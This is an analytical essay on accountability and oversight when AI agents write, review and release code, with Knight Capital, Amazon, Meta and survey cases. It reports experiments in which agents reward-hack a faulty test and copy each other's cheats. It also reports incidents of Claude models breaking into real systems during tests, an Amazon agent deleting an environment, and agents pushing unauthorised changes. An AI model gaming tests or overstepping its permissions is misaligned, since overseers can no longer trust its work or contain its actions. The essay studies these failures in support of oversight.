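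Knight's staff had time to act before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading was under way, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

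Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether other systems could send bad orders for a different reason. A company reviewing an AI incident could easily make the same mistake if it only adds the faulty change to its test cases.

The chief executive's certification did not help. In March 2012 he had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as an unintentional drafting error he had missed. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error. Signing an annual certification can therefore become as routine as approving a permission prompt, unless the signer asks for evidence that the limits work.

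Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The order named only the firm, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls. An agency whose errors mainly harm the public, as Robodebt's did, has no such incentive, so a rule for such an agency would need heavier penalties or personal consequences for officials.

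The trading rule is also easier to write than a rule for most AI outputs. A broker can express all its orders in dollars and add them up, but code changes and prescriptions have no common unit of harm. Meta's daily caps limit the number of changes, which is a crude substitute for measuring harm. A regulator copying Rule 15c3-5 would have to choose what to cap in each field, such as the number of records an agent can delete or patients it can treat before someone checks the results.

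### Who should answer for output that nobody read

In his October essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, puts the responsibility on the company that uses the model. He argues that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data, and that a provider's assurances don't relieve its customers of responsibility. He would treat every advanced model as an insider risk, like an employee with access to important systems who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control.

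The controls should therefore be outside the model, and no model should be responsible for verifying its own work. Nadella also wants an "emergency brake", so that an authorised person can always pause or shut down a model mid-task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Microsoft sells security software to companies and would benefit if they took this advice, but much of the advice is long-established practice for human staff.

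The Knight case suggests that being able to stop a system isn't enough. Knight's technicians also needed to know when to disconnect the router, and they spent the 45 minutes looking for the cause. An organisation should name the person who can stop the system, decide in advance when they should do so, and make clear that they can act before anyone understands the problem. Even then, stopping the system won't recall an order or email it has already sent.

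In *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026), the programmer Mark Seemann considers what happens to the person who approves a release. He starts from a July post in which Robert C. Martin, a well-known writer on programming, said he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote and relied on extensive tests instead. Seemann accepts that reading code was never foolproof, and sees no inherent barrier to a process in which nobody reads it. But even if that process makes fewer mistakes than people do, some will be serious. A court can't imprison a language model, so he expects the court to look for the person who signed off on the release.

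The Volkswagen emissions scandal, Seemann's example of individual developers facing punishment, is a poor guide to honest mistakes because Volkswagen designed its software to cheat emissions tests. After an accidental fault, a court would be more likely to ask whether the organisation had taken reasonable care. Evidence about permissions, tests and monitoring would matter at least as much as whether someone had read the faulty line of code.

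He also compares unread code with Tesla's driver-assistance system, which Denmark approved in June 2026 on the condition that the driver remains responsible. He expects people to "play the odds". Denmark's condition raises a problem close to Green's objection to human oversight, because the driver takes the blame for errors they may have little chance of preventing. Holding someone responsible is fairer, and more likely to improve safety, when that person can change the system.

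Software teams don't agree on who is accountable when one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports that in a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. But the requester may have had no say in the reviewer's permissions or the release threshold. It would make more sense for the requester to answer for what they asked for, and for whoever set the release rules to answer for those rules.

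Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary guidance published in January 2026, holds people ultimately accountable for agents. It asks organisations to divide responsibilities in advance among their leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and to agree on responsibilities with outside suppliers. This would at least prevent disputes after an incident about who was responsible for setting a limit.

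CodeRabbit, an AI review company that sponsored the LeadDev survey, enforces the requester's share of accountability. Most of its low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, the company sends that engineer's changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. This resembles Meta's rules for runbooks, except that the permission applies to a person instead of a runbook.

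### Shared errors and cheating that spreads

In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. An AI reviewer may repeat a misunderstanding by the agent that wrote the code. If an agent misreads which date format Canadian customers want, a second copy of the same model may make the same mistake and approve the change.

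Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. They were told not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

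Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, each of which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In later experiments, Vaid planted a cheat and varied what else the agents saw.

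| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. A reviewer that accurate would probably have blocked most of the new cheats too, though the work would have been wasted. The spread of cheating is much more dangerous when the check that accepts the work is faulty.

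Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see unlabelled code from six neighbours. With one planted cheater, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Agents may cheat less in ordinary work, because the agents in Vaid's experiments had no honest way to pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, never copied it, and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so no developer's models can be assumed immune.

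Under automated release, later agents read merged code as a record of accepted work. One false negative could therefore make others more likely, which would violate the rule of three's assumption that errors are independent. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. The audit result suggests that reverting a bad change will help only partly if agents can still read the reverted code.

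### Permissions that don't match the plan

Containment works only if someone configures it correctly. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. A correct configuration would have kept them out of those systems however they behaved.

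In December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, was interrupted for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources and described by GeekWire. Engineers had reportedly let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Stack, Amazon replied that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

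The two explanations are compatible, since the agent could have chosen a destructive step and the role could have allowed it. In Amazon's version, whoever set up or checked the role is responsible, which is right if people no longer approve each action. A written list of permissions can't show that the limits are enforced, so someone should try the forbidden actions before launch and after every configuration change.

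### Missing measures and fading skills

Aggregate monitoring can't reveal harm that an organisation doesn't measure. Only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations track defects that reach live products, while 30% said they track how much AI their developers use. An organisation that doesn't track such defects can't tell whether automated release has made its software worse.

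Amazon's senior engineers admitted a similar problem in a memo reproduced by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They would prefer to measure long-term results, but those results arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. Some teams have instead counted AI use or code changes. The engineers call these measures "deeply flawed" but say they correlate well with the results that matter, and expect this to continue for some time. The correlation helps track productivity but gives little warning of rare, serious faults.

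Monitoring also depends on someone being able to step in when the numbers look wrong. Only 26% of the survey's respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. Incomplete understanding would make an emergency harder to handle, as would a loss of skill, which these answers don't measure.

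A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues provides more direct evidence of lost skill, from Polish endoscopy centres that had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The comparison wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

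Knight's technicians had to deal with a function the company had not used for nine years, and their first repair made things worse. Organisations can prepare for such failures by having staff rehearse stopping the system and restoring an earlier version. Sampled audits may also help, since they keep some people reading the outputs.

### The case for keeping human review

Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the open-source database software Apache DataFusion, argues for much more human review than the companies in the earlier cases use. He writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) that AI-generated code is often "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom. He doesn't know of any important live system that agents build and maintain without people doing much of the reviewing.

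DataFusion's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb now reads changes that others have already approved, because maintainers increasingly seem to approve code only because an agent approved it. After he asked for clarity, one change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191. Several contributors had also submitted patches for individual database queries, and each patch introduced bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began designing a general solution.

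These examples support human review of what to build and how, which Vercel calls alignment. A test can show that a patch handles one query, but not that the project needs a different design. The examples are weaker evidence that a person must read every small correction to a date format. Lamb also notes that human-written code often has the same faults. His project receives code from strangers whose agents it can't control, whereas a company can give its own agents narrower tasks. Still, the earlier company cases don't contradict his claim about whole systems, because Meta, Vercel and Anthropic all keep people reviewing their most sensitive code.

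Human review has also stopped actions that nobody had planned for. In a UK AI Security Institute test, a reviewer stopped a code contribution that an AI system was not authorised to make. At Anthropic, a reviewer caught a fix that one agent had asked another to push. These examples don't show how often reviewers catch such actions, but a risk classifier built from past cases could easily miss unexpected behaviour of this kind.

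It is less clear whether Amazon brought back human approval after outages in its online shop. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Ars Technica carried the story as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). A copy of the report headed *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* attributes the requirement to a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president.

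Amazon called the report of new approval requirements false. It said only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for the meeting, and that Amazon had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the later one. CNBC also reported that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

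The documents are good evidence that a senior manager wanted closer checks, but they don't establish that Amazon adopted the sign-off rule. The AWS outage is a firmer example, because Amazon itself said it had responded with "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer, or whether the requirement covers access for agents. If the peer reviews the decision to grant access and not each command, Amazon added the human check to permissions, where it says the fault was.
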